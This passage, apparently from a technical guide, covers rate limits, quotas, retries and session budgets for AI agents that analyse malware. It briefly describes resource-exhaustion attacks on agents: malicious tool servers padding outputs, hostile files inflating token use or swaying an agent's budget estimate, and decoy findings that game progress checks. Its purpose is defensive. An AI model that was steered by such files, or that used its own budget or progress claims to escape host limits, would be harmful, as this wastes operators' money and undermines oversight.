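Stopped runs are also worth storing, along with the limit that stopped them. If analysis of a function timed out after 60 seconds, the host can refuse another 60-second attempt in a later session and return the partial result immediately. The result of a run that finished within 60 seconds is valid for any longer limit.

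Only the host should write to the cache. If the agent could store results, a file that misled it once could cause it to save a false listing for every later session. The cache also gives little protection against an attacker who changes one byte in each copy, since every copy then has a new hash.

### How often agents reach their limits in benchmarks

Published evaluations of reverse-engineering agents give some idea of how often limits take effect. David and Gervais allowed five minutes per program and three attempts at an answer, with a separate timeout for each command. Of the 60 runs, 31 ended at the time limit (6 of 20 for GPT-5.5, 11 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14 of 20 for Kimi K2). The agents submitted no answers in those 31 runs and succeeded on the first attempt in the other 29, so no run reached the cap on attempts. In some of the failed runs, the agent had already found the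 code that checks the password but kept exploring. David and Gervais deliberately chose a tight time limit, and an expert might well need more than five minutes for the hardest programs.

The time limit did little to control token use. The runs that timed out used between 73,000 and just over 1 million tokens. Kimi K2 used the most, on a simple password program that GPT-5.5 solved in 26 seconds with 15,000 tokens. The most expensive run, by GPT-5.5, cost $3.39 in five minutes.

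*Reveree* limited agents to $3 and 30 rounds of planning per challenge. It tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 challenges and recorded 852 failed runs. Half of these reached the $3 limit, 19% reached the limit on rounds, and 2% timed out or were killed by the system. The agent gave up in another 25%.

Few of these runs succeeded when the limits were raised. With a budget of $5 per challenge, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 4 of the 28 challenges on which it had run out of money, and GPT-5 solved 3 of 29. With a cap of 50 rounds, GPT-5 solved one of the nine challenges on which it had run out of rounds. The other runs reached the higher limit too or hit another one. The researchers conclude that the agents failed more from a lack of competence than from a lack of resources, which fits their finding that failed runs repeated commands and reanalysed the same program more often than successful ones.

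Successful runs were also much shorter than failed ones. Across all models, 85% of solutions came within five minutes. On the harder of the two sets of challenges, the median solved run took 1.9 minutes and the median unsolved run took 12.2. A five-minute cutoff would have saved most of the time spent on failures but lost about 15% of the solutions. In malware analysis, those might include the files that matter most, since many of the quick successes were on easy programs. The budget increase was also small, so the experiment doesn't show what these agents could do with ten times the budget.

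## Sharing API quotas during incident response

Outside services limit the requests they accept through their APIs, the interfaces that other programs use. A security team doesn't control these limits, whereas it can raise the limits on its own decompilers in the middle of an incident. Most API limits apply to a whole account or organisation, so agents and analysts share one allowance.

Agents are most likely to exhaust a shared API quota during an incident, when both they and the analysts need more lookups. Suppose a team receives 20 alerts on a normal day and an agent makes ten lookups for each, or 200 in total. Then a break-in produces 150 alerts in one morning. The agents now need 1,500 lookups, and the analysts need a few hundred more because they are investigating the same machines by hand. If the quota is 1,000 a day and requests are served in the order they arrive, the agents could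 use it up before the analysts finish their lookups, because agents send requests much faster than people.

An attacker can add to the load. Checking the ten thousand fake domain names in the earlier file would take 20 days at 500 lookups a day. An intruder could also set off minor alerts on unimportant machines, and each alert would start another session.

A sudden increase in usage can cause an API to refuse requests even when usage stays below the ordinary limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a "ramp limit", which caps how far an organisation's usage can rise above its recent peak each minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their usage by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Going from one million to five million tokens a minute takes four such increases, or about an hour.

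There is little evidence that agents have exhausted a shared quota during a real incident. The clearest cases involve people and ordinary software. In *Advanced hunting API CpuQuotaExceeded*, a Microsoft forum post, zlate81 (2025) described running into a processor-time quota "quite often" while searching for threats. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that a plugin that retrieves logs for the analysis product Splunk can cause requests to be refused. The runaway sessions in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues slowed other work, but they shared a server with it rather than a quota. Agents can send the same requests as a person or a plugin, so they could plausibly exhaust a shared quota, but none of this evidence shows how often they do.

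### Limits of four kinds of service

The table compares a reputation service, a service that searches records from a company's computers, a cloud audit log and a model provider. VirusTotal, the reputation service, belongs to Google and checks files and addresses with many antivirus engines. Its *Public vs Premium API* gives the limits for the free public API, and it publishes separate limits for VirusTotal AI, a free service for agents. The other figures come from Microsoft, AWS's *LookupEvents* and Anthropic.

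| Service | Limit over a short period | Limit over a longer period | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, public API | 4 requests a minute | 500 a day | One account |
| VirusTotal AI | 60 lookups a minute | 1,000 a day | One agent identity or user account |
| Microsoft advanced hunting, through the API | At least 45 queries a minute, 3 minutes per query | Processor time, renewed every 15 minutes | The whole organisation |
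| AWS CloudTrail event lookup | 2 requests a second, up to 50 events each | None listed | One account in one region |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Start tier | 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute | $500 a month | The whole organisation |

VirusTotal doesn't allow commercial products or services to use its public API, and it prohibits registering extra accounts to get around the limits. A company therefore normally needs a paid contract, which specifies separate limits. These contracts start at $5,000 a year for low API volumes in VirusTotal's (2025) price list. According to VirusTotal's *Understanding Consumption*, all members of a group share the paid quota, so it can still run out for everyone at once.

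A few queries can exhaust an organisation's processor-time quota for Microsoft's advanced hunting API, and Microsoft then blocks further queries until the next 15-minute cycle. An agent could use a large part of that quota by searching 30 days of records from every computer when it needs one hour from one computer. Analysts may still be able to run queries in Microsoft's web portal, which has separate quotas, but the agent could block every other tool that uses the API.

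CloudTrail, which records actions in an AWS account, allows two event lookup requests per second in each account and region. Those two requests return at most 100 events, so an agent needs at least 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours, to retrieve a million events. If an analyst looks up events in the same account and region during that time, the analyst and the agent slow each other down.

Anthropic doesn't count input read from the cache towards its rate limit, so the number of calls an organisation can make depends on caching. In the 40-call session used earlier to estimate costs, the last prompt has 199,000 tokens. If the cache has expired, the whole organisation can make only ten such calls a minute. If the cache is still valid, only the 5,000 new tokens count, and the organisation can make 400 calls a minute.

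### Token buckets

Anthropic enforces its limits with a token bucket, a common method of rate limiting. The "tokens" here are permits to make a request, not units of text. Each account's supply of permits refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. A request uses one permit, or several if the service counts something other than requests. If too few permits are left, the service refuses the request.

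With a maximum of *B* permits and a refill rate of *r* per second, an account that starts with a full bucket can make at most this many requests in *t* seconds:

*B* + *r* × *t*

For example, if *B* is 10 and *r* is 1, an agent can send ten requests at once after a quiet period and then one a second, for a total of 70 in the first minute. A smaller bucket allows only smaller bursts. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second, so an agent that sends ten at once could have some refused even if it sends nothing else that minute.

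VirusTotal AI uses fixed windows instead. Its count resets every 60 seconds, so an agent that makes 60 lookups in the first five seconds has to wait 55 seconds for the next one. Its daily quota resets at midnight UTC. OPSWAT's *Rate Limiting* explains that the daily quota for its reputation service resets 24 hours after the first request, so a host that uses both services has to track the two daily resets separately.

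### Refusals, backoff and jitter

When a client exceeds its quota, services usually refuse the request with HTTP status code 429 ("too many requests"). The response may include a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait. The wait is 10 seconds in an example from Microsoft and 3,557 seconds, almost an hour, in one from Cisco's *Rate Limits*, which covers a security product. The host can wait 10 seconds within the session, but for an hour's delay it should queue the lookup and let the agent continue without it.

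Retrying early can make the delay longer, because Microsoft and OpenAI count refused requests towards the limit. If the response has no Retry-After header, the usual method is exponential backoff, where the host roughly doubles the wait after each failure, for instance from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8. The host should also limit the number of attempts and the total time spent retrying.

Jitter is a random delay added to each client's wait so that clients don't all retry at once. Suppose 20 sessions share a bucket that holds up to ten permits and gains one a second. The service rejects a request from each session and sets a retry delay of 30 seconds. The bucket is full by then, but if all 20 sessions retry at once, ten fail again. If each session waits up to 30 seconds longer, chosen at random, a request arrives every 1.5 seconds on average. The bucket refills faster than that, so all 20 should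 succeed.

Waiting doesn't resolve every 429. When an organisation reaches the monthly spending cap of its tier, Anthropic returns a 429 without a Retry-After header, and every retry fails until the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap. The host can recognise this case from a separate error code in the response. For its main API, VirusTotal lists a single error code for exceeding the minute, daily or monthly quota, so the host has to track its own usage to know how long to wait. The host can also query VirusTotal for its current consumption without using any quota.

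### How one lookup becomes 64

Retries multiply when several layers of software make them independently. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from a book on running large services, describes three layers that each try a request up to four times. One user action can then cause 64 attempts (4 × 4 × 4) on the database.

An agent can easily have three such layers:

1. The reputation service's client library sends the request up to four times before it reports a failure.
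2. The host's own code for the tool calls the library up to four times, which makes 16 attempts.
3. The model sees an error and requests the lookup up to four times, which makes 64.

This means one lookup can lead to 64 attempts. VirusTotal AI counts an attempt towards the quota even if it fails after the service has accepted it. If a fault causes every attempt to fail this way, 16 lookups use up the day's quota of 1,000 without returning an answer.

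Retries can also keep a service overloaded. In another example from Google, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. The 100 refused requests return a second later on top of the new ones, so 200 fail, then 300. The server may stay overloaded even if new requests fall to 9,000 a second, because it's still spending resources on requests that will fail.

The simplest solution is to let only one layer retry. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) suggests zero or one retry in the lower layers and leaves the rest to the higher ones. For an agent, the host's code for the tool should handle retries, because each retry by the model also requires a model call. The developer has to turn off retries in the client library, and the host should tell the model that the tool's code will repeat the lookup. If that layer is limited to four attempts, a lookup causes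 at most four requests.

A shared cap on retries helps when many lookups fail together. Google suggests a limit such as 60 retries a minute for a whole process, after which failed requests are not retried. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a token bucket that loses tokens with every retry and regains them when requests succeed.

### Looking up 1,800 file hashes

Suppose responders collect 1,800 file hashes from affected machines and start checking them on VirusTotal at 09:00 UTC, with the whole day's quota still available.

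| | Public API | VirusTotal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed if only the minute limit applied | 7.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Daily quota runs out | At 11:05, after 500 hashes | At about 09:17, after 1,000 hashes |
| Last hash | At 01:15 on the fourth day | At about 00:13 on the second day |
| Total time | 64 hours and 15 minutes | About 15 hours and 13 minutes |

The daily quota determines the finishing time in both cases. On the public API, the agent checks 500 hashes in two hours and five minutes on the first day, then waits until the quota resets at midnight UTC. It checks another 500 on each of the next two days and the last 300 on the fourth. The per-minute limit determines the finishing time only if the whole list fits within the day's remaining quota. With a paid contract for 60 lookups a minute and 20,000 a day (illustrative figures), all 1,800 would take half an hour.

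VirusTotal's *More intelligible API quotas, onboarding handholding and VTDIFF fix* (2022) announced a clearer quota display because users often did not realize that the most restrictive of the three quotas applies.

Removing duplicates and hashes the team has recently looked up can save a lot of time. If only 600 of the 1,800 hashes are distinct and the team already has recent answers for 150 of those, 450 remain, few enough to check in one day on either service. The public API would take just under two hours instead of 64, and VirusTotal AI would take seven and a half minutes.

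### Making a fixed quota go further

The host should prepare lookups in this order before it sends them:

1. **Remove duplicates.** VirusTotal AI counts every repeated lookup, even for a hash it doesn't know, so the host should combine identical requests from different sessions and give each session the answer.
2. **Use stored answers.** The host keeps each answer with its date. An answer that a file is unknown should expire sooner than a malicious verdict, because VirusTotal may receive the file an hour later.
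3. **Batch the rest, if the service counts batches as single requests.** One advanced-hunting query can search for 200 hashes and counts as one call, though it still uses processor time. In VirusTotal's older API, a request with several hashes saves time but counts once per hash.
4. **Rank by value to the investigation.** A program that ran on a server holding everyone's passwords comes before an attachment that nobody opened. Each file or alert also needs a cap, so that one sample can't push out everything else.
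5. **Reserve capacity for people.** Analysts need some of the quota for questions that no agent has asked.
6. **Send everything through one limiter.** This is a program that holds the API key and decides which request goes next. If ten agents each keep to 4 requests a minute, they send 40 together.

The limiter belongs in the gateway, the part of the host that every model and tool call must pass through. Analysts' lookups should go through it too. If analysts use the service's website or another tool instead, the limiter will undercount, so it has to check the account's actual consumption regularly.

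An agent shouldn't use uploads in place of lookups. Uploading an unknown file to VirusTotal AI doesn't use the query quota, but VirusTotal shares the file with its community and partners, and the file may contain confidential data. The current instructions allow an upload only when the user explicitly asks for it. In May 2026, VirusTotal's *VTAI* still told agents to upload new samples themselves and to check with VirusTotal before every tool call that involved an external file. An agent that follows the May instructions would use up its query quota much faster.

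### Reserved shares and strict priority

There are two main ways to divide a quota between agents and people. With reserved shares, each group has its own part of the quota. With strict priority, the limiter serves people first and gives agents what is left. The table compares the two for a quota of 1,000 lookups a day, with 700 reserved for agents and 300 for people.

| Situation | Strict priority | Reserved shares |
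|---|---|---|
| Agents want 1,000 lookups in the morning, and an analyst needs 50 in the afternoon | The analyst gets none until midnight UTC | The agents stop at 700, and the analyst gets all 50 |
| Analysts need nothing all day | The agents can use all 1,000 | 300 lookups go unused |
| An analyst's script sends lookups continuously | The agents get none | The agents keep their 700 |

Giving analysts priority over agents works well for the per-minute limit, because permits return quickly and an analyst waits a minute at most. It doesn't protect the daily quota, which agents can exhaust before the first analyst sends a request. So the limiter should reserve part of the daily quota for people and prioritize their requests within each minute.

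To avoid wasting unused lookups, the limiter can release the reserve to the lookups still in the queue about ten minutes before midnight UTC. That leaves enough time because agents making 60 lookups a minute can use up 300 in five minutes.

Some providers already let a team stop its agents from using up the quota its analysts need. Anthropic lets an organisation set a lower limit for one workspace, a section of its account with its own API keys. In its example, the organisation has 40,000 input tokens a minute and limits one workspace to 30,000. The other 10,000 remain available to everyone else, along with anything that workspace doesn't use. A team could put its agents in the limited workspace and its analysts in another. Microsoft limits each app in an organisation to five requests for identity and access reports every ten seconds. If the team registers the agent as a separate app, the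 agent's requests won't count towards the limit for the analysts' tools.

Processor time is harder to reserve because the limiter can measure how much a query uses only after it has run. The limiter can allow agents one query at a time, record the processor time each query uses, and pause the agents when the total reaches a fixed limit for each 15-minute cycle.

When agents' lookups exceed their share of the quota, the limiter should pause the least important sessions and let the others finish. If it instead refuses every third lookup, all sessions may end without a reliable verdict. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* similarly recommends that overloaded services refuse a consistent subset of clients so that the rest can work normally.

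### Reporting a refused lookup

The greatest danger of a refused lookup is that the agent treats the missing answer as a clean result. VirusTotal warns users of its agent service that "absence of evidence is not evidence of safety". The host should therefore keep five outcomes apart:

| Response from VirusTotal | What the agent may conclude |
|---|---|
| A report with detections | Some engines flagged the file on the date of the analysis |
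| A report with no detections | No engine flagged it on that date, which doesn't prove that it is safe |
| Not found (404) | VirusTotal doesn't know the file |
| Analysis pending | The result isn't available yet |
| Refused (429) | Nothing, because VirusTotal didn't check the file |

Older software can mistake an exhausted quota for an empty result. According to VirusTotal's *How consumption quotas are handled*, version 2 of its API signals an exhausted quota with the code 204 instead of 429. In HTTP, 204 normally means success with no content, so a host that checks only for success would pass the agent an empty report, which looks as if no engine had found anything. Microsoft's batches can cause a similar mistake, because a batch returns 200, the standard success code, even if the service has refused some of the requests inside it. The host has to check each request, and Microsoft's client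 libraries don't retry the refused ones automatically.

The host should determine the outcome from the response itself and give the model an explicit result, such as this illustrative one:

```
lookup:         file hash, 1 of 1,800
status:         NOT CHECKED
reason:         daily quota used up (HTTP 429)
verdict:        none
next attempt:   the host will retry after 00:00 UTC; do not request again
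```

The last line prevents the model from repeating the request in a loop. If the lookup could change the verdict, the agent should leave the case open or use another source, such as a sandbox run.

The final report should also state how many lookups were never made. "12 malicious files found among 1,800" is misleading if the quota ran out after 500. A better summary would be "500 of 1,800 checked: 12 with detections, 400 without, 88 unknown; 1,300 not checked". The host can fill in these counts from its own records, so they don't depend on the model's memory of a long session.

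CloudTrail returns log events one page at a time, starting with the most recent. If it refuses a request for a page and the agent stops there, the agent misses the oldest events, which may include the original break-in. The host should record the time of the earliest event it received, so that the agent can report "no suspicious logins since 14:20" instead of "no suspicious logins".

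## Choosing the size of a session budget

A security team has to accept the quotas of outside services, but it decides how much an agent may spend on a file. If the limit is too high, a hostile file can waste a lot of money and time before the session ends, but if it's too low, the agent stops on ordinary files and an analyst has to finish the work.

### Limits for a call, a session, a case and the organisation

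Microsoft says the usual control is a monthly cap on a team or an account key. The cap takes effect only after the expensive session has ended, and the bill doesn't show which session was responsible. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports from public GitHub issues of agents overspending, and notes that a single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before an operator notices.

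A limit on each call isn't enough either. In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, no model could write more than 16,384 tokens per call, but the malicious server spread the output over several calls, so the total went far beyond that. A team therefore needs limits at several levels, such as these illustrative ones:

| Limit on | Amount | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | $0.84 | A huge prompt or answer | Hundreds of ordinary calls |
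| One session | $5 | A loop | The same loop in every session |
| One case (all sessions for one incident) | $150 | Many expensive files in one incident | Several incidents on the same day |
| The organisation | $300 a day | Any further spending that day | One case uses half the amount |

The session limit doesn't control total spending, because sessions run in parallel. Forty sessions capped at $5 each can spend $200, and an attacker can trigger them by sending 40 emails, each with a different hostile file attached. No session exceeds its own limit, so only the case limit stops the spending before it reaches $200.

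Each limit has to count all usage below it. In a test by Microsoft, two agents shared a $2 limit, but each counted only its own spending, so together they could have spent $4. Zhang and colleagues also recommend always enforcing the strictest applicable limit. An analyst could then lower the limit for a routine file but not raise it above the company's limit.

### Deriving a limit from earlier sessions

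*Bounded Autonomy* sets its limits from recorded benign runs, meaning runs in which nobody is trying to exhaust the agent. The file being analyzed may still be malware, and a team that measures only harmless files would probably set the limit too low.

The paper calculates a limit for each part of a task, but the method also works for a whole session:

1. Run the agent on a varied set of files, with a limit so high that it rarely takes effect.
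2. Give each run a score, which is the budget it needed.
3. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest and choose the accepted share of overruns, *a*.
4. Take the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up, and add a small margin. The margin in the paper is 2%.

With 50 runs and *a* = 0.10, the rank is 51 × 0.90 = 45.9, so the limit is the 46th smallest score. With *a* = 0.01, the rank is 51 × 0.99 = 50.49, which rounds up to 51. There is no 51st score, so 50 runs are too few to set a limit that only 1% of runs should exceed. Setting that limit requires at least 99 runs, while a limit that 5% should exceed requires at least 19.

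The formula uses *n* + 1 because it counts the next run along with the *n* earlier ones. If the next run resembles the earlier runs, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 positions around the 50 sorted scores, so the probability that it is at or below the 46th score is 46/51, or about 90%. Even for the largest of the 50 scores, the probability is only 50/51, or about 98%.

Before each call, the host has to set aside the most the call could cost, and it gets the unused part back afterwards. *Bounded Autonomy* therefore scores a run by its highest total of earlier spending plus this reserve. That score is higher than the amount the run spent, and the difference can be large, since the default estimate in Khan's software set aside four to six times what calls actually cost.

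The paper also fits a baseline to other runs, subtracts it from each score, and adds a baseline back at the end. A team with one type of file can skip the baseline and use the amounts directly, but it should still calibrate separately for each model and kind of task, as the paper does. In the paper's benign tests, agents used two to three times as many tokens on telecom tasks as on airline bookings, so a single limit would have been too tight for telecom or too loose for airline bookings. Token use could easily differ as much between Android apps and Windows programs.

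#### Incomplete runs and the missing guarantee

*Bounded Autonomy* gives an incomplete run an infinite score, because nobody knows what it would have needed to finish. With 50 runs and *a* = 0.10, the method works with up to four incomplete runs. If there are five, the 46th score is infinite and there is no usable limit. This restriction is serious because the agents in the paper failed 14% to 24% of ordinary test tasks.

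A malware team can repeat the incomplete runs with more money, but the agent will fail on some files no matter how much it spends. The team could instead calibrate on completed runs only. The limit then covers about 90% of the sessions that would succeed, which is probably what the team wants, but the 90% figure doesn't apply to sessions that would fail.

The paper states that its procedure gives no distribution-free coverage guarantee, so the share of overruns is not guaranteed to stay below *a* for every data distribution. The 90% figure above holds only if new runs resemble the old ones, and they may not if the team encounters a new malware family, switches models or updates the decompiler. A team also learns much less from 50 variants from one campaign than from 50 unrelated files.

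Several limits together cause more false stops than any one of them. If a team sets separate limits for money, calls and elapsed time, each with *a* = 0.10, the three limits together could stop up to 30% of benign runs. To keep the total at or below 10%, the team can divide *a* by three. With 50 runs, each limit is then the largest score for that resource among those runs.

#### Letting a model or a forecast set the limit

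An agent shouldn't set its own budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict upper and lower bounds for the budget they would still need. Strong agents weren't necessarily good at this, and even after an agent was trained for the task, its predicted range contained the true value at most 47% of the time. In malware analysis, text in the file being analyzed could also influence the estimate.

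A separate forecasting program may do better. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts a session's remaining token use from records of earlier sessions. In a replay of recorded runs, as many runs finished under budgets based on these forecasts as under a fixed budget, using 21.3% fewer tokens. A host can use such forecasts to end hopeless sessions early, but should not use them to raise the maximum, because a hostile file that increases a session's token use would also raise the forecast.

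### Four limits within a session

A dollar limit takes effect only after most of the money is spent. To stop their padded tool results sooner, Zhang and colleagues combined a dollar limit with limits on context size, growth and the number of calls. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The table compares the moderate settings with the ordinary 40-call session used earlier to estimate costs, in which each tool result has 5,000 tokens.

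| Limit | Moderate setting | Effect on the ordinary session |
|---|---|---|
| Context size | 20,000 prompt tokens in one turn, 50,000 in the session | Stops it at the fifth call |
| Growth between two calls | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the growth is over 2,000 tokens | None |
| Number of tool calls | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls in one turn, 15 calls in total | Stops it at the sixth turn |
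| Cumulative cost | $0.10 | Stops it by the eighth call on Claude Sonnet 5.5, even with caching |

All three settings stopped each of 41 recorded attacks. The growth limit was the main reason attacks stopped early. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from the moderate setting, five of the six types of attack ran for two to four more turns and cost 4 to 15 times as much. Spending can exceed the cost limit, because the limit blocks the next call but can't reverse the cost of the last one. One attack designed to avoid the other limits reached $0.105.

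The moderate growth limit interrupted only 2 of 1,050 benign executions, both with very short first prompts. But these executions averaged about three turns, so the result is weak evidence about sessions of 40 turns. A single 70,000-token decompiler listing would also trigger the limit. A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens stopped no benign executions in the same tests, but it took an average of 4.7 turns to catch attacks, compared with 2.3 for a slightly adjusted growth limit.

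The limit on calls interrupted all 60 test workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that a long series of calls counted against a session only if its context was also growing suspiciously. The revised rule interrupted none of the 60 and, together with the other limits, still stopped all the recorded attacks. The cost limit then stopped seven workflows.

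Malware analysts shouldn't copy these numbers, and Zhang and colleagues advise against it. Three of the four limits would end an ordinary analysis almost immediately.

### Attacks that stay within the cap

Zhou and colleagues tested caps on session tokens and tool calls against their malicious tool server. The caps limited resource use, but the attack succeeded on most models, even under tight caps, by using as much of the allowance as it could. The agent still gives the user a correct answer, and the host may never have to stop the session.

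A session cap limits the resources an attack can use, but it does not detect the attack. A lower cap would tighten that limit but stop more legitimate work.

The full defence in *Bounded Autonomy*, which includes more than budgets, shows both effects. On ordinary tasks, it hardly changed token use, and success rates stayed at 76% with one model and rose from 83% to 86% with the other. Under the heaviest attack with repeated padding, it reduced average use on Qwen3.8-Flash from 275,000 tokens to 213,000, but the success rate fell from 57% to 43%. Against a single oversized tool result, it cut use from 913,000 tokens to at most 219,000, and the success rate fell by only three percentage points.

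The harm from a false stop depends on whether the agent would have succeeded with a larger budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) examined agents that had to turn their own abilities into a cheap, reusable tool. A budget of 5 million tokens stopped 21 of 60 runs. Repeating those 21 without the stop improved some results substantially, but 47 of the 60 runs still fell short of the model's direct performance, compared with 48 before. *Reveree* similarly found that raising the budget for reverse engineering from $3 to $5 helped only a few failed runs succeed.

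For a security team, a false stop can still be the more expensive mistake. At an illustrative $60 an hour, an analyst who needs 20 minutes to finish an interrupted analysis costs the team $20. Raising the session cap from $2.50 to $5 adds at most $2.50 for each hostile file, so the increase pays for itself if it prevents at least one false stop for every eight hostile sessions that spend the full extra amount. This calculation covers only money. Elapsed time and shared lookups need tighter limits because a session that uses too much of either delays other people's work.

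### Extending the budget after verified progress

A host can also start with a small budget and add to it as the agent makes progress. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 24 workflows on Mistral Small 4, each with ten milestones that the host could check exactly. They compared a fixed limit of $0.10 with one that started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and $0.16 after all ten, which left money for the final answer.

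| | Fixed budget | Budget extended on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Sessions stopped by the budget before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per session | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |
| Cost per completed task | 18.3 cents | 12.3 cents |

The extended budget cost more per session but less per completed task. The trial had no third group with a fixed $0.16 budget, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checks and how much from the extra money. The checks should matter most when an attacker is trying to obtain that money, but the trial measured ordinary workflows with the other three limits switched off.

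Caching also affected the comparison. Under the fixed budget, the agent completed 9 of 12 tasks when its session ran second and could use a warm cache, but only 4 of 12 when it ran first. Under the other policy, it completed 11 of 12 in either position. A tight dollar limit can therefore stop or allow the same work depending on what is cached.

### What counts as progress in malware analysis

Progress was easy to check in these experiments because *Bounded Autonomy* used customer-service tasks, where the host can look in a database to see whether the agent has changed a booking. In malware analysis, the host has no similar way to confirm that the agent has understood a program. It can only check individual findings, and an attacker can prepare some of them in advance.

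| Finding | How the host can check it | How an attacker can exploit the check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has unpacked the program | The result is a valid program with a new hash | Add more layers |
| The agent has decrypted the settings | The agent's script produces the same text when the host runs it again | Include false settings |
| The program contacts a certain address | The address appears in sandbox traffic | Contact decoy addresses too |
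| A certain input triggers the deletion of files | The sandbox run with that input deletes test files | Add a harmless decoy trigger |
| The agent has read 50 new functions | The host's own record of decompiled functions | Add thousands of meaningless functions |

The sandbox checks are the most useful because they test what the program does. The function count is too easy to inflate, so it doesn't justify spending more money. The model's statement that it has almost found the answer shouldn't affect the budget at all. Zhang and colleagues likewise ignore a model's or tool's reports of its own progress.

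These checks confirm that a finding is real but not that it matters. The host should therefore set a short list of questions before the session starts, such as "which address does the program contact?" and "what triggers the deletion?". Each question can release extra money only once, so a file with a hundred decoy addresses adds no more to the budget than a file with one. *Bounded Autonomy* has a similar rule that the agent can't create subtasks with their own budgets.

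A good analysis of a harmless file may produce nothing to verify, because there is no malicious address or hidden trigger to find. The starting budget has to be large enough to finish such an analysis, or the host will stop the agent before it can clear the file. A well-protected malicious file may also reveal nothing until late in the session. An analyst can then decide whether to spend more money on it, up to the case limit.

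### A complete budget for one file

The following budget is for the 400 KB Windows program from the mail filter, analysed with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The limits and the output price of $10 per million tokens are illustrative. The host stores prompts in the one-hour cache.

| Resource | At the start | After two verified findings |
|---|---|---|
| Model spending | $2.50 | $5 |
| Model calls | 40 | 70 |
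| Context in one call | 200,000 tokens | Unchanged |
| Output in one call | 4,000 tokens | Unchanged |
| One tool result | 8,000 tokens | Unchanged |
| Growth between two calls | 12,000 tokens | Unchanged |
| Triage and decompilation | 130 seconds | Unchanged |
| Symbolic execution, if the agent's question justifies it | 10 minutes | Unchanged |
| Reputation lookups | 15 | Unchanged |
| Elapsed time | 30 minutes | Unchanged |

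The limit of $0.84 per call assumes that the cache has expired and the provider has to store the whole prompt again at $4 per million tokens. A prompt of 200,000 tokens then costs $0.80, and 4,000 tokens of output add $0.04. Khan warns that providers may bill for hidden reasoning that an ordinary output limit doesn't cover, so with a reasoning model, the host should also use the provider's own setting for limiting reasoning.

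In the earlier 40-call session, input cost $1.18 with the one-hour cache. If the model writes 500 tokens per call, output adds 20 cents, for a total of $1.38. Just before the last call, the session has spent about $1.34. The last call should cost 4 cents, but the host has to set aside 84 cents in case the cache has expired, so the session needs a budget of $2.18. If $2.18 is the 46th smallest score in 50 runs, the 2% margin raises it to $2.22, and the team rounds up to a starting amount of $2.50. A limit of $2 would have ended the session three calls early, even though it is more than the whole session costs.

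Each verified finding extends the session budget by $1.25 and 15 calls. The 40th prompt has 199,000 tokens, so the host has to shorten the older results before the session can continue. If it cuts them to 300 tokens each, the next 30 calls cost about $1.10, and the whole session costs about $2.50. The rest of the $5 covers two expired caches and the reserve for the last call.

The growth limit of 12,000 tokens equals the longest permitted tool result plus the longest permitted answer. It takes effect only if several results arrive at once or one of the other limits has failed.

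**Time and lookups.** The tools can run for at most 730 seconds. Seventy model calls add 700 seconds, assuming ten seconds each, for a total of about 24 minutes. The 30-minute limit doesn't increase when a session makes progress, because people are waiting for the verdict. Forty sessions a day, each limited to 15 lookups, use at most 600 of the 700 daily lookups that the earlier example reserved for agents.

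The host should warn the agent before the money runs out. Microsoft's system switches to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget, which would be $2 here, and tells the agent to answer with the information it already has. In Microsoft's own small test, 26 of 27 runs finished under the cap with all the controls on, compared with 18 of 27 with none.

These amounts also determine the case limit, which is $150 for 40 files. The team guarantees each session its starting $2.50, for a total of $100. The other $50 goes into a shared pool that pays for 40 extensions, enough for 20 sessions to reach the full $5. Without the guarantee, if the first 30 files were hostile, their sessions could use up the whole $150, and the agent would never open the last ten.

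## Enforcing limits and handling an interrupted analysis

A budget works only if the host tracks usage itself. The model has only its context to work from, which doesn't show what other sessions are using. The host may also have shortened the record of earlier calls, and the file under analysis can contain false figures, like the fake memory errors in the macOS implant. The host can include the remaining budget in the model's context so that the model can plan its work, but it should never take a usage figure from the model's output.

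The gateway must be the agent's only route to the services it uses. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the operator's platform controls the credentials for the model and the tools, so every request has to go through the gateway. An agent that had the provider's API key could call the model from a script, and those calls would not appear in the account.

### Reservation, dispatch, settlement and release

Many existing tools check spending only after a call has returned. Khan gave six setups a limit of 2 cents and a task on Claude Sonnet 4 that made the agent retry repeatedly. Three limited the number of steps or turns, and two counted dollars after each call. All five exceeded the limit in each of 30 runs. The sixth, Khan's own software, set money aside before each call and never exceeded the limit. The 30 runs were almost identical, so they show how the mechanisms work but not how often agents overspend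 in practice.

*Bounded Autonomy* handles every call in four steps:

1. **Reservation.** The gateway calculates the most the call could cost and sets that amount aside. It saves the reservation to disk before it sends anything. If the remaining budget is too small, it refuses the call.
2. **Dispatch.** The gateway records that it is sending the request, then sends it.
3. **Settlement.** When the provider reports the usage, the gateway charges the actual cost and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget. It does this even if the call failed.
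4. **Release.** The gateway checks the result and only then passes it to the agent.

For example, before its last call, the 40-call session in the previous section had spent $1.34 of its $2.50 budget.

| | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | $1.34 | $0.00 | $1.16 |
| After reservation | $1.34 | $0.84 | $0.32 |
| After settlement | $1.38 | $0.00 | $1.12 |

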